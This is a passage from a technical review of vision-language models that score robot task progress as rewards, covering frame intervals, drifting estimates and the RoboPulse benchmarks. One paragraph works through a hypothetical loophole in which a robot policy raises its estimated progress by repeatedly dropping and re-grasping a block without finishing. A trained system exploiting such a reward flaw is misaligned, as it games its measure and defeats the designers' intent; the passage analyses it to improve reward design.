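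On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 85.8% of the time before this training. The table shows the results for different ways of choosing the frames. The F-score measures how well the estimates separate 100 successful attempts from 100 failed ones.

| Frames compared | Calls to VLAC | F-score | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frames, no accumulation | 32 | 0.04 | 88.3% |
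| Four evenly spaced frames | 96 | 0.09 | 90.1% |
| Eight evenly spaced frames | 224 | 0.17 | 89.3% |
| Milestones | 32 | 0.20 | 91.3% |

The call counts are consistent with 32 checks per attempt. Each check takes three comparisons with four frames and seven with eight. Evenly spaced frames shift as the attempt gets longer, so the system has to repeat the earlier comparisons at every check. Milestones stay fixed, so each check takes only one new call.

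Bai and colleagues then reached 94.4% by starting with short attempts and lengthening them during training. One reason they give for starting short is that short attempts need fewer comparisons, so less error accumulates.

An F-score of 0.20 is still very low. Calling every attempt a success would score 0.67 on this test, so VLAC must be missing most of the successes. The policy may improve anyway because GRPO only needs better attempts to score higher than worse ones, whether or not the scores cross a threshold.

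Going from four to eight evenly spaced frames is the closest any of these papers comes to testing the interval. This shortens the gap from a third of the elapsed attempt to a seventh. The F-score nearly doubled, but the policy's success rate fell by 0.8 points, or about four attempts out of 500, which is too little to count as a real difference. Bai and colleagues tried only one milestone spacing, 64 steps.

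They value the accumulation formula partly because one pessimistic score can't wipe out the total. But the same limit can understate a real loss of progress. Moving back from frame 190 to frame 100 of the block video has a label of −90/10, or −900%, but Bai and colleagues give the range of VLAC's scores as −100 to 100. Since a score of −100 doubles the unfinished share, one comparison can't increase it by more than that.

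Suppose an attempt is 90% complete and a dropped block sets it back to 50%. The unfinished share should grow from 10% to 50%, but with this limit it grows only to 20%, and v falls to 80. If the arm then brings the attempt back to 90%, it completes four fifths of what remained, and an accurate judge gives +80, which raises v to 96. The arm has gained six points by dropping the block and picking it up again, and it could approach 100 by repeating this without ever finishing. A shorter interval would help if the loss were gradual, because the loss could be spread over several negative scores, but not if it happened within one step.

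Bai and colleagues don't report this loop. They did find an attempt with an estimated progress of 97% that the simulator counted as a failure, and they attribute such cases to a mismatch between the simulator's exact rules and what the images show.

### The interval as an evaluator's setting

The example code on the model page for InternRobotics' *VLAC* reduces a video to five frames per second and compares frames five apart, so the scoring gap is one second, five times the shortest gap used in training. According to a comment in the code, scoring every frame takes more time.

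Editing either number in this code changes the gap. Results from the example's values apply to a gap of one second, and VLAC might do better or worse at another gap. If an evaluator tells a judge which subtask the robot is on and also doubles the interval from 5 frames to 10, an improvement can't be credited to the extra information alone. To compare models fairly, an evaluator could run each at several gaps, measured in seconds, and report all the results.

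None of the papers on VLAC and its uses varies the interval by itself:

| System | Frames that VLAC compares | Tested or only set |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC, training | 0.2 seconds apart in at least half of the pairs, any distance in the rest | Only set |
| VLAC, robot learning | One step apart, length of a step not given | Only set |
| TT-VLA | Not specified, with a reward at every step | Only set; the tests vary how often the policy updates |
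| Retrieve-then-Steer | A fixed interval Δ apart | Only set in the main experiments |
| EVOLVE-VLA | Up to 64 steps apart | Spacing only set; the tests vary how the system picks the frames |

### What a short interval costs a large model

TimeRewarder uses a small image network that can easily score every frame. VLAC has billions of parameters, and scoring the 20-second block video takes 20 calls at one-second intervals, 100 at 0.2-second intervals and 200 if it scores every frame. Adding a reference recording increases the compute needed for each call. InternRobotics' example uses six reference images in addition to the two being compared.

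In Zhai and colleagues' largest experiment, eight robots learned to place the bowl with 80% success after 64 attempts each, which took 24.6 minutes, or about 23 seconds per attempt. At one comparison per second, eight robots generate 8 requests per second. At 0.2-second intervals they generate 40, and checking at every step whether the task is done doubles the number of requests. Zhai and colleagues report that a reward takes less than 0.1 seconds to compute. At 0.1 seconds each, a single copy of the model that handled one request at a time could process 10 per second. Batching raises this limit, but some requests then have to wait for the batch to fill.

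How much a delay matters depends on what the system does with the score. If it only stores rewards for later training, slow scoring slows learning but doesn't affect the attempt in progress. TT-VLA changes the policy during the attempt, so the robot must either wait for the scores or keep acting on the old policy. EVOLVE-VLA uses the progress estimate to decide when to stop. If scores arrive late, the robot wastes time on a finished task, and one score that is far too high can end a promising attempt early.

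Rounding is another problem at short intervals. InternRobotics' example leaves decimal scores off, so the judge outputs whole percentages. In a task that takes 60 seconds at a steady pace, the exact score for the first 0.2 seconds is 0.33%, which rounds to zero. The score for each 0.2-second interval stays below 0.5% until 40 seconds remain, so even a perfect judge would output zero for the first 20 seconds. At one-second intervals, the first score is 1.7%, which rounds to 2%.

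Small errors also accumulate, but they compound instead of simply adding up as in the earlier calculation. Suppose the arm stands still and the judge gives +1% each time instead of zero. Each comparison then multiplies the unfinished share by 0.99. After 20 seconds, v is 18% with one-second intervals and 63% with 0.2-second intervals. To keep the error at 18% with the shorter interval, the judge's average bias would have to be about 0.2% per comparison, which is less than the 1% step between the scores it can give.

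## Robo-Dopamine: combining a short comparison with two long ones

VLAC accumulates short comparisons, so its errors compound over an attempt. A comparison with a fixed anchor frame accumulates nothing, but it has to span a long gap. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, use both kinds. Their judge compares the robot's current state with the previous state, with the start of the task and with the finished task. Each comparison gives an estimate of progress, and the system averages the three. (A version of the work appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026 as *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*.)

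Robo-Dopamine compares frames using a vision-language model with 3 or 8 billion parameters. The model receives the instruction, reference images of the task's start and finish, and two sets of images to compare. Each set can include a front view and a view from each wrist, which helps when the gripper blocks one camera. The model outputs a whole-number percentage between −100% and +100%. Tan and colleagues trained it on 35 million examples from about 3,400 hours of robot, simulation and human video.

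### Spacing by subtask

The progress labels start from keyframes, which people place in each demonstration at the boundaries between subtasks. The system then samples the same number of states from every subtask, however long the subtask lasts. In a video of L frames with N subtasks, the number of states between two neighbouring keyframes is

m = ⌊⌊L/C⌋ / N⌋,

where C sets how densely to sample and the brackets mean rounding down. If the keyframes and the states between them form the sequence 0 to M, state i gets progress i/M.

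If the block video has four subtasks and C is 12, then ⌊200/12⌋ gives 16 states, four between each pair of consecutive keyframes. These four states split each subtask into five steps, so the video has 20 steps, each worth 0.05 of the total progress.

| Subtask | Length in frames | Frames between sampled states | Progress by keyframes | Progress by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the block | 80 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
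| Grasp and lift | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Carry to the bowl | 80 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Lower and release | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Two seconds of grasping and lifting count as a quarter of the task instead of a tenth. The sampled states are four times closer together in time during grasping and lifting than while the arm is reaching, so the training data include pairs of frames a short time apart where the task changes quickly.

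Within a subtask, the labels still depend on elapsed time. If the arm hovers for half of the reaching time, the hover gets half of that subtask's progress, or 0.125. Giving each subtask an equal share of progress is also a convention. If an annotator treats the grasp and the lift as two subtasks instead of one, that part of the video gets 0.40 of the progress rather than 0.25.

Keyframes affect the labels and the training gaps, but not the scoring gap. Nobody marks keyframes in the robot's own attempts, so the states compared during reinforcement learning have to be spaced some other way. Tan and colleagues don't report this spacing for their robot experiments.

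### The hop

The judge outputs a quantity that Tan and colleagues call a hop. For a state p with progress Φ_p and a later or earlier state q with progress Φ_q, the hop is

H = (Φ_q − Φ_p)/(1 − Φ_p) for a gain, and

H = (Φ_q − Φ_p)/Φ_p for a loss.

A hop measures a gain as a share of the progress that remained, and a loss as a share of the progress the robot had already made. A gain of 0.05 is a hop of 0.05/0.9, or 0.056, when progress is 0.1, and a hop of 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, when progress is 0.9. A loss of 0.05 is a hop of −0.5 when progress is 0.1 and −0.056 when it is 0.9.

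The rule for gains is the same as VLAC's, with keyframe progress in place of time. The rule for losses differs, which removes the loophole in EVOLVE-VLA that let an arm gain by dropping the block and picking it up again. A drop from 90% to 50% is a hop of −0.4/0.9, or −44%, which is well inside the allowed range and brings the estimate to exactly 50%. The recovery is a hop of +80%, which brings the estimate back to 90%.

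To recover progress from a hop, the system reverses the formula. For a forward step, this gives VLAC's update rule:

Φ_t = Φ_(t−1) + H(1 − Φ_(t−1)).

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − Φ_(t−1) − H(1 − Φ_(t−1)), and taking out the common factor leaves

1 − Φ_t = (1 − Φ_(t−1))(1 − H).

Each forward step therefore multiplies the unfinished share by 1 − H. A backward step, where H is negative, multiplies the finished share Φ by 1 + H. The judge's output always lies between −1 and 1, so both factors lie between 0 and 1. An estimate that starts at 0 always stays between 0 and 1, however wrong the hops are.

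Plain changes can add up to more than 1. If a judge scores each of the 20 steps in the block video at 0.06 instead of 0.05, the total is 1.2. If the judge makes every hop 20% too large, the estimate is about 0.57 instead of 0.5 halfway through, and it ends at 1.

### Why a bounded estimate still drifts

The estimate can stay between 0 and 1 and still be wrong. Suppose earlier mistakes have raised it to 0.9 when the true progress is 0.5. The robot advances to 0.55, and the judge correctly outputs a hop of 10%. The estimate rises to 0.91, so the error shrinks only from 0.40 to 0.36. If the estimate reaches 1, forward hops no longer change it, and only a negative hop can lower it.

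Random errors also make the estimate drift towards 0.5. Suppose the arm stands still at a progress of 0.9, and the judge outputs +2% and −2% equally often. These errors average zero, but a hop of +2% raises the estimate by 0.002 and a hop of −2% lowers it by 0.018. The first comparison therefore lowers the estimate by 0.008 on average, and after 50 comparisons the average estimate is about 0.65. Below 0.5, the estimate drifts upwards instead. A shorter interval means more comparisons per second, so the drift is faster if the judge's errors stay the same size.

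### Balancing the training pairs

Pairs of states drawn at random from demonstrations mostly show small gains, so a judge trained on them would get few examples of large losses. Tan and colleagues therefore divide the range of hops into equal bins (for example, 25) and fill each bin with the same number of pairs. Within each bin, they then balance the pairs over several ranges of temporal distance (for example, four).

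The second step is needed because the size of a hop doesn't determine the time between the states. A hop of 50% can be a single step from 0.90 to 0.95 or ten steps from 0 to 0.50. If large hops always came with long gaps, the judge could learn to estimate elapsed time instead of progress.

This mixture of training gaps is very different from TimeRewarder's, which favours neighbouring frames. With 25 bins, hops between −4% and +4% make up only 4% of the balanced pairs. Tan and colleagues add further pairs with almost no change, for example 5% of the total, and label them exactly zero to stop the judge from assigning progress between images that look the same. This probably also trains the judge to score real changes of that size as zero, which would be a reason not to make the scoring gap too short.

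### Three estimates of the same state

For each new state, the system computes

- from the previous state: Φ_I = Φ_(t−1) plus the change that the hop implies,
- from the start: Φ_F = H(start, current),
- from the goal: Φ_B = 1 + H(goal, current).

The comparisons with the start and the goal need no conversion because progress is 0 at the start and 1 at the goal. For example, a state at 0.7 is a hop of +0.7 from the start and −0.3 from the goal. The final estimate is the unweighted average of the three estimates.

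The long comparisons correct drift quickly, so an error in the accumulated estimate matters for only a few steps. If the previous estimate was 0.15 too high and both anchored estimates are right, the new error is at most 0.05, and after the next comparison it is at most 0.017.

For the same reason, the short comparison can't keep the average away from the anchored estimates for long. Suppose progress is at 0.6 and the arm's grip on the block slips, which sets it back by 0.1. Only the short comparison detects the slip, while both anchored estimates stay at 0.6. The average falls to 0.567, then returns to 0.589 at the next comparison. The robot receives a third of the penalty it should get, and the reward from the next comparison cancels most of that.

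Averaging also adds the anchors' noise to every reward. If each anchored estimate has an independent error of 0.05 and the short comparison adds an error of 0.01, the change in the average from one state to the next has an error of about 0.029. That is lower than the 0.071 from a single anchor, but almost three times the error of the short comparison alone. With these numbers, the average is better than the short comparison only because it doesn't drift.

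Each state requires three comparisons instead of one. Tan and colleagues say the model's slow inference could be a bottleneck for training on a robot, and they plan to look for ways to speed it up.

### Does the interval matter?

Tan and colleagues plot the estimated progress of one attempt at intervals of 10, 25, 50 and 100 frames, and the curves largely overlap. The project page for *Robo-Dopamine* has demonstrations at the same four intervals. The overlap is encouraging, but if the curves show the average of all three estimates, some of it is guaranteed, because two of the three depend only on the current state and an anchor and would be the same at any interval.

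A broader test measures value-order correlation on seven datasets with three ways of sampling frames. The 8-billion-parameter model, using several cameras, averaged 0.96 on keyframes alone, 0.96 on frames spaced evenly between keyframes and 0.94 on frames spaced evenly across the whole recording. As sampling became denser, the older model GVL fell from 0.20 to 0.13, while VLAC, also older, rose from 0.24 to 0.33. Tan and colleagues write that the older models tend to get worse with denser sampling, which fits GVL but not VLAC. These figures don't measure the effect of the short comparison separately.

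### The ablation on real robots

The most direct evidence for combining gaps comes from three real-robot tasks, on which Tan and colleagues trained policies with all three comparisons together and with each one alone.

| Comparisons used | Average success |
|---|---|
| Previous state, start and goal | 85.0% |
| Previous state only | 70.0% |
| Start only | 65.7% |
| Goal only | 62.5% |

The combination beat the best single comparison by 15 points, a large difference for real-robot learning. Of the three comparisons used alone, the short one did best, despite its drift. The goal comparison may have come last because the goal image has to come from another attempt, in which the objects may lie in slightly different places, and the judge has to ignore those differences.

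However, the table contains only averages over three tasks, so the three single comparisons could easily rank differently on other tasks. No policy trained with the two anchors alone, so it's unknown how much the short comparison adds. Averaging three noisy estimates would help somewhat even if they all had the same gap. The experiment also didn't vary the interval to the previous state. A longer interval would have meant fewer comparisons and less accumulated error, so the short comparison alone might have done better.

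The system also uses the progress estimate to detect success, which complicates the result further. An attempt counts as a success once the estimate reaches 0.95, and the robot then receives a reward of 1 on top of the shaping reward γΦ_(t+1) − Φ_t. Errors in Φ don't change which policy is best if they affect only the shaping reward, but rewarding false successes can. If the single-comparison runs used the same rule, a drifting estimate would have corrupted their success signal as well as their progress rewards.

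Two other changes lowered success sharply. Success fell to 41.3% when Tan and colleagues replaced the shaping reward with the plain difference in progress, and they report that the arm learned to stop in states that were merely good enough. Success fell to 63.2% when they skipped the fine-tuning step, in which the judge trains on one human demonstration of the new task.

On eight real tasks, the full system achieved 95.2% success, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning with only a success reward. It needed 150 attempts to reach 80% of its final success rate, and the success-only method needed 183. In simulation, the final rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but the full system needed 395 attempts, compared with 560 for the success-only method.

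### When the two anchors disagree

A robot in training reaches situations that no demonstration contains, and the judge may wrongly report high progress there. Tan and colleagues noticed that the start and goal comparisons tend to diverge in such situations. Their system therefore has an optional check, which first computes the relative disagreement

D = |Φ_B − Φ_F| / (mean of Φ_B and Φ_F),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. It turns D into a weight w = exp(−αD²), which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls towards 0 as the disagreement grows. The new estimate is

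Φ_t = Φ_(t−1) + (w/2)(mean − Φ_(t−1) + short change).

When w is 1, the result is the average of the anchors' mean and the short estimate, so the short comparison counts for half instead of a third. When w is near 0, the estimate stays close to its previous value.

In simulation, Tan and colleagues set α to 20. The weight is then 0.76 if the anchors give 0.8 and 0.9, but about 0.0001 if they give 0.1 and 0.2, even though the difference is the same. Tan and colleagues want the check to be stricter at the beginning, where they consider precise guidance most important. But the judge outputs whole percentages, and at a progress of 0.1, a disagreement of about two percentage points is enough to halve the weight. The estimate could therefore easily stand still for much of the early task.

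The check also discards the short comparison when the anchors disagree, even though that comparison may be the accurate one. Suppose the block rolls off the table. The scene looks like neither the start nor the goal, so the anchors diverge and the estimate freezes at its old value. The arm gets no penalty for the drop. If the anchors agree again two seconds later, the estimate falls then, and the arm is penalized for whatever it is doing at that moment. The anchors can also agree when both are wrong, because both comparisons can make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues' ablation doesn't compare runs with and without the check.

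### Robo-Dopamine 2.0: images from before and between

Comparing the current frame with the start skips more of the attempt as it goes on. In the block video, a judge that compares the start with frame 120 can't tell whether the arm carried the block smoothly or dropped it on the way. The change in progress is the same either way, but in repetitive tasks the judge may need the frames in between to measure progress. If a robot has to insert the same part four times, the images after the second and third insertions may be identical.

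*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also gives the judge panels, which are grids of small frames in chronological order. One kind of panel shows what happened before the earlier of the two states, and the other shows what happened between them. The main version uses three-by-three grids. Nine images evenly spaced between the start and frame 120 are 12 frames apart. If the block falls at frame 70 and the arm picks it up again at frame 95, the images at frames 72 and 84 show the block lying on the table.

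During an attempt, the panels for the comparison with the start show images from between the two states. For the comparison with the previous state, they mainly show earlier images, since there may be none in between. The comparison with the goal includes no such images, because the goal image isn't a moment of the current attempt.

The grid holds a fixed number of images, so the time between them grows with the frame gap. Over a full 200-frame attempt, the images are 20 frames apart, and an event that leaves no trace after two seconds can fall between them. Repeated motion can again be missed if one cycle takes as long as the time between images.

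Over five groups of test videos, the model's mean value-order correlation was 0.986 with panels and 0.967 without them. A model trained without panels also scored 0.967 when tested without them, so the first model's lower score wasn't caused by losing an input it had learned to rely on. The model trained without panels scored 0.977 when tested with them.

More than half of the rise from 0.967 to 0.986 comes from one group of videos, whose correlation rose from 0.906 to 0.958. Xu and colleagues made these videos by using an image generator to edit successful recordings in ways that don't affect progress, such as putting a board in front of the gripper or changing the background. But the panels in this test came from the unedited recordings. A robot with a real obstruction in front of its camera would have that obstruction in its earlier images too, so this part of the gain may not carry over.

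The images from between the two states also contributed little to the gain. Xu and colleagues varied the number of these panels while keeping the panels of earlier images. With three-by-three grids, adding one in-between panel raised the correlation from 0.991 to 0.993 for the new model and from 0.988 to 0.992 for the original Robo-Dopamine model. Five panels gave 0.988 and 0.982, both lower than with none, perhaps because too many images share the same input budget. Most of the benefit must come from the earlier images. They also make it easier to work out how much of the attempt has passed, which alone is enough for a high correlation on successful videos.

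### Large hops before small ones

Xu and colleagues also changed the order of the training examples. They sorted the pairs by the absolute size of the hop and put the largest 40% of each type of pair into one pool and the rest into another. The first half of training used 200,000 pairs from the large-hop pool. The second half used another 200,000, with 75% small or zero hops and 25% large hops to keep the model from forgetting the large ones.

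The idea resembles starting with long gaps and shortening them later, but differs because a large hop can cover a short gap, as a single step near the end of a task does. The order also applies only to the judge's training and doesn't change the gap used for scoring.

The effect was tiny. Mean correlation was 0.9872 with the ordered training and 0.9858 when the model trained on the same examples in shuffled order. Without the 25% replay it was 0.9866. Replaying 30% gave 0.98722, practically the same as the 0.98724 for 25%, and replaying 60% gave 0.98668. Xu and colleagues trained each version once, and a second run with a different random seed might differ by as much as these versions do.

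The second half of training mattered more than the order. On videos that require memory of earlier events, the correlation rose from 0.9860 after training on large hops alone to 0.9953 after the second half. Some of that gain may come from training twice as long.

### Results with robots

The second version of Robo-Dopamine also trains on recordings edited to show failures, such as an empty gripper or the wrong object, and gives these failures negative progress. A failure at the halfway point of the original recording gets −0.5. Xu and colleagues tested the edited recordings and the panels, separately and together, on three simulated tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark and one real task. In the real task, an arm had to fit a block with four holes onto four pegs four times in a row.

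| Reward | RoboTwin, mean success | Successful insertions out of 80 | All four insertions, out of 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 85.8% | 48 | 8 |
| Plus progress, without panels or edited recordings | 72.2% | 46 | 7 |
| Plus progress with panels | 75.1% | 67 | 13 |
| Plus progress with edited recordings | 80.6% | 50 | 9 |
| Plus progress with both | 86.8% | 71 | 15 |

The policies with only a success signal trained for 1,000 rounds instead of 300 in simulation and 300 attempts instead of 200 on the real robot. The full version still roughly matched them in simulation and clearly beat them on the real task. Each policy trained only once, so the small differences are uncertain.

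In the real task, adding the panels led to 21 more successful insertions, both with and without the edited recordings. Without the panels, the progress reward did no better than a simple reward for each insertion. This fits the problem Liu and colleagues described for TimeRewarder, where moments that look alike receive an average label. Xu and colleagues' progress estimates from this task also jump up and down at the repeated positions when the judge gets no earlier images, and follow the true order more closely when it gets them.

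## RoboPulse: how accurately judges read small, medium and large changes

None of the systems described so far was tested with only the scoring gap changed, so their results don't show how much more accurately a judge reads a large change than a small one. RoboPulse, a benchmark from *PRM-as-a-Judge*, comes closest to measuring this. It contains 1,800 pairs of moments from 816 tasks, with both moments in a pair taken from the same attempt. The judge decides whether the second moment shows more or less progress than the first. The pairs are divided into three ranges by the size of the change.

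### How RoboPulse builds its pairs

Annotators divide each recording into phases and keep only those where progress rises steadily. They leave out stretches where almost nothing changes, the arm moves back and forth without net progress, or the direction of progress is unclear. Progress values then come from Robo-Dopamine's keyframe formula, with C set to 30.

In the block video, this formula places one state halfway through each of the four subtasks. The task then has eight steps, each worth 0.125. The closest states, in the short subtasks, are 10 frames apart, and the smallest possible hop is 12.5%. So RoboPulse's small changes are probably much larger than the one-frame changes that TimeRewarder scores.

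The three ranges divide the hop scale evenly:

| Range | Size of hop | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small | up to 33.3% | 748 |
| Medium | 33.3% to 66.7% | 500 |
| Large | 66.7% to 100% | 552 |

As in Robo-Dopamine's training data, the number of frames between the two images varies within each range. Half of the pairs show gains and half show losses. Since progress only rises in the phases the annotators kept, the losses must be pairs shown in reverse order.

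The recordings come from four real-robot datasets, three simulators, one collection made with a handheld gripper and one of first-person human videos. Each of the nine sources supplies 200 pairs.

### Accuracy by size of change

The table shows the share of correct answers, where guessing would score 0.50. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B are general vision-language models that were not specially trained to judge robot progress.

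| Judge | Small | Medium | Large | Rise from small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.05 |
| VLAC | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.18 |
| GVL | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.26 |
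| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.15 |

The margins are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of pairs. They are slightly wider than the totals of 748, 500 and 552 would suggest, because the published averages give equal weight to real robots, simulators, the handheld gripper and people. The 200 pairs of people therefore count as much as the 800 from real robots. (The calculation assumes that each source has the same mix of small, medium and large pairs.)

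The general models are much more accurate on large changes than on small ones. On small hops, Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5.2 do no better than guessing, and Gemini is at most slightly better. On large hops, Gemini is about as accurate as VLAC and GVL. Robo-Dopamine improves by only 5 points from small to large hops, barely more than sampling error could produce, and its lead over Gemini shrinks from 26 points to 8. Designers therefore have a strong reason to choose a wide gap if the judge is a general model, but a much weaker one if it is a specialised model like Robo-Dopamine.

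*PRM-as-a-Judge* defines micro-resolution as the ability to tell small changes apart, so that two nearby states get different scores if they differ in a way that matters for the task. RoboReward, which grades an attempt in whole numbers from 1 to 5, lacks this ability. Its accuracy on small hops is between 0.06 and 0.14 depending on the dataset, far below guessing, presumably because both states in most pairs get the same grade and a tie counts as wrong. VLAC can also answer zero, so some of its errors on small hops may be ties.

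### Does the simple noise model fit?

If a judge's error has the same size for every pair, accuracy should follow the bell-curve calculation used earlier, with the signal growing in proportion to the hop. The next table shows the accuracy this model predicts for small and large hops when the error is set to match each judge's accuracy on medium hops. The predictions assume that hops are spread evenly within each range.

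| Judge | Small: predicted | Small: measured | Large: predicted | Large: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| VLAC | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| GVL | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The model fits Gemini well and VLAC roughly. Accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5.2 rises more from medium to large hops than the model predicts. These two judges may detect a change only once it is big enough to describe in words, such as a drawer going from open to closed.

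Robo-Dopamine is much more accurate than predicted on small hops, possibly because it was trained on hops of every size, with labels made in almost the same way as the benchmark's. On large hops, its accuracy stops improving at 0.85, below the 0.96 expected from noise alone.

The results by dataset explain this ceiling. On DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings from many different places, Robo-Dopamine scores 0.67, 0.63 and 0.63 on small, medium and large hops. On the other eight datasets, it scores at least 0.93 on both medium and large hops. VLAC's score on the same DROID pairs rises from 0.76 on small hops to 0.97 on large ones, so progress can be judged from these recordings. Robo-Dopamine seems to misinterpret something in them, and widening the gap doesn't correct the error.

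These figures by dataset come from the appendix of *PRM-as-a-Judge*. The other judges' results match those in the main text, but Robo-Dopamine's are about ten points higher, and the paper doesn't explain why. Averaging the appendix figures in the same way gives Robo-Dopamine 0.89, 0.95 and 0.95 for small, medium and large hops. On these figures its lead is larger, but it still gains little from larger hops and still does far better on small ones than the noise model predicts.

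The same paper tested judges on noisy images. It blended random noise into each image separately, so the noise in the two images of a pair can't cancel. With 10% noise, Robo-Dopamine's overall accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.75, and VLAC's from 0.71 to 0.66. The paper doesn't break these results down by hop size. The simple model would predict the largest loss of accuracy when the signal is moderate, since the accuracy of a judge that is already guessing can't fall much further.

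### What hop size leaves out

A hop is a share of the remaining or completed progress, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of seconds. In the block video, a 33.3% gain takes about 67 frames at the start but fewer than 7 frames when 20 remain.

Hop size also depends on both the amount of change and the stage of the task. According to *PRM-as-a-Judge*, the two moments in each pair come from the same phase. If each of the block task's four subtasks is a phase, the largest possible gain is a hop of 25% in the first, 33% in the second, 50% in the third and 100% in the fourth. All large gains would then come from the last subtask and, for the same reason, all large losses from the first. Some of the higher accuracy on large hops may therefore come from the first and last subtasks being easier to recognise.

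RoboPulse keeps only steady phases, which removes the main drawback of a long gap. No pair spans a drop and a recovery, so a wider gap never hides a mistake. The scores also don't depend on which action caused the change. Because RoboPulse measures how reliably a judge reads the sign of a change, long gaps would score better even for a robot that needs short ones to learn which movement went wrong.

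The judges also received different inputs. The general models saw images of the task's start and finish and up to three camera views of each moment, and had to answer +1 or −1. VLAC saw two images and the instruction. GVL, a way of prompting a general vision-language model, saw the starting scene and gave each moment a percentage. GVL's small-hop accuracy was 9 points higher than Gemini's, so the form of the question may matter, although the two also saw different reference images.

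Robo-Dopamine's lead also needs some caution because the two papers share authors. Tan is first author on Robo-Dopamine and one of three equal first authors on *PRM-as-a-Judge*, and several other people worked on both. This doesn't make the results wrong, but the benchmark measures progress in the way Robo-Dopamine was built to measure it.

Newer models have since replaced the general models tested here. Later benchmarks include some of the newer models, but they use different recordings and rules, so their scores can't be added to the RoboPulse table.

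### RoboPulse++: one-second steps

*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) expanded RoboPulse into RoboPulse++, which covers whole attempts, including failures. It has 700 recordings, sampled at one frame per second. People marked 2,244 intervals in these recordings and labelled the direction of progress in each. A judge's output at each second counts as correct if its direction matches the label of the interval it falls in.

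The benchmark compares two styles of judging. In pair style, a judge sees two neighbouring frames, one second apart. In sequence style, it sees many frames in order and scores them together. A general model in sequence style scores every frame of an interval from 0 to 100, and the sign of the difference between neighbouring scores is its answer. Each difference still spans one second, but the model sees all the frames of the interval before scoring them.

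The benchmark also helps specialised models with continuous outputs by averaging each model's last five one-second changes before reading the sign. For a model that scores each frame, this is equivalent to comparing frames five seconds apart. If errors are independent and progress is steady, a model that gets the sign right 60% of the time at one second would get it right 90% of the time at five. A pair judge gains less. The general models get no smoothing, so the benchmark compares specialised models at an effective gap of about five seconds with general models at one second.

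Smoothing also delays the detection of a loss. Suppose progress rises by 0.05 per second and then falls by 0.04 per second. Two seconds into the fall, the average still contains three gains and two losses, so it is positive even if every score is perfect. It turns negative a second later. RoboPulse++ excludes the first two and last two sampled moments of each interval, which hides part of this delay but also removes any interval with four or fewer sampled moments. A block that slips and lands within a second may therefore never enter the results, although the earlier calculations suggest that short gaps are best at detecting sudden drops.

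The table gives the results for the specialised models. Robo-Dopamine appears three times, once for each of the comparisons that it normally averages.

| Judge | Rises recognised | Falls recognised | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine, compared with the start | 92% | 50% | 79% |
| Robo-Dopamine, compared with the goal | 88% | 55% | 72% |
| Robo-Dopamine, compared with the previous frame | 84% | 57% | 62% |
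| RoboMeter | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| GVL | 78% | 47% | 51% |
| VLAC | 38% | 22% | 26% |

The three Robo-Dopamine rows use the same model and videos, so they are useful evidence about the gap. The short comparison detects the most falls but also produces the most false alarms. Comparing with the start produces the fewest false alarms but misses half of the falls. This pattern is consistent with short comparisons being sensitive to sudden losses and noisy during steady progress. However, smoothing affects all three rows, and how each comparison handles its anchor may matter as much as its length.

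VLAC's accuracy is 35% here, compared with an average of 71% on RoboPulse. One-second steps contain much less change than most RoboPulse pairs, and VLAC's training labels are zero when two images are almost identical. Frequent predictions of zero would explain why it detects so few changes in either direction.

### Pairs against sequences

Sequence style had mixed effects on the general models:

| Judge | Accuracy, pair / sequence | Falls recognised, pair / sequence | Predicted falls that were real, pair / sequence |
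|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% / 36% | 29% / 7% | 50% / 81% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59% / 52% | 21% / 13% | 51% / 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% / 46% | 21% / 16% | 34% / 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% / 50% | 15% / 14% | 47% / 79% |

Overall accuracy rose for two models and fell for the other two. All four predicted losses of progress less often, but those predictions were correct much more often. A reward based on these sequence scores would rarely penalize the robot wrongly, but it would miss at least five in six losses of progress.

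Several accuracies are below 50%, even though there are only two correct answers, so many outputs must have been neither a rise nor a fall. In pair style, GPT-5.4 recognised 37% of rises. If it had called all the other rises falls, hardly any of its predicted falls would have been real, yet almost half were. In sequence style, giving neighbouring frames equal scores has the same effect as a missing answer. Such ties are likely when changes are small and scores are whole numbers, as with VLAC's rounding.

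The benefit of reading a sequence is clearer when the meaning of a change depends on what happened earlier. A robot may complete a step and later undo it, and two neighbouring frames may not show that the step was ever complete. In such cases, RoboMeter, which processes a whole recording together, detected 90% of falls in task progress, while Robo-Dopamine's comparison with the start detected 41%. Over the full benchmark, the two were close, at 54% and 50%.

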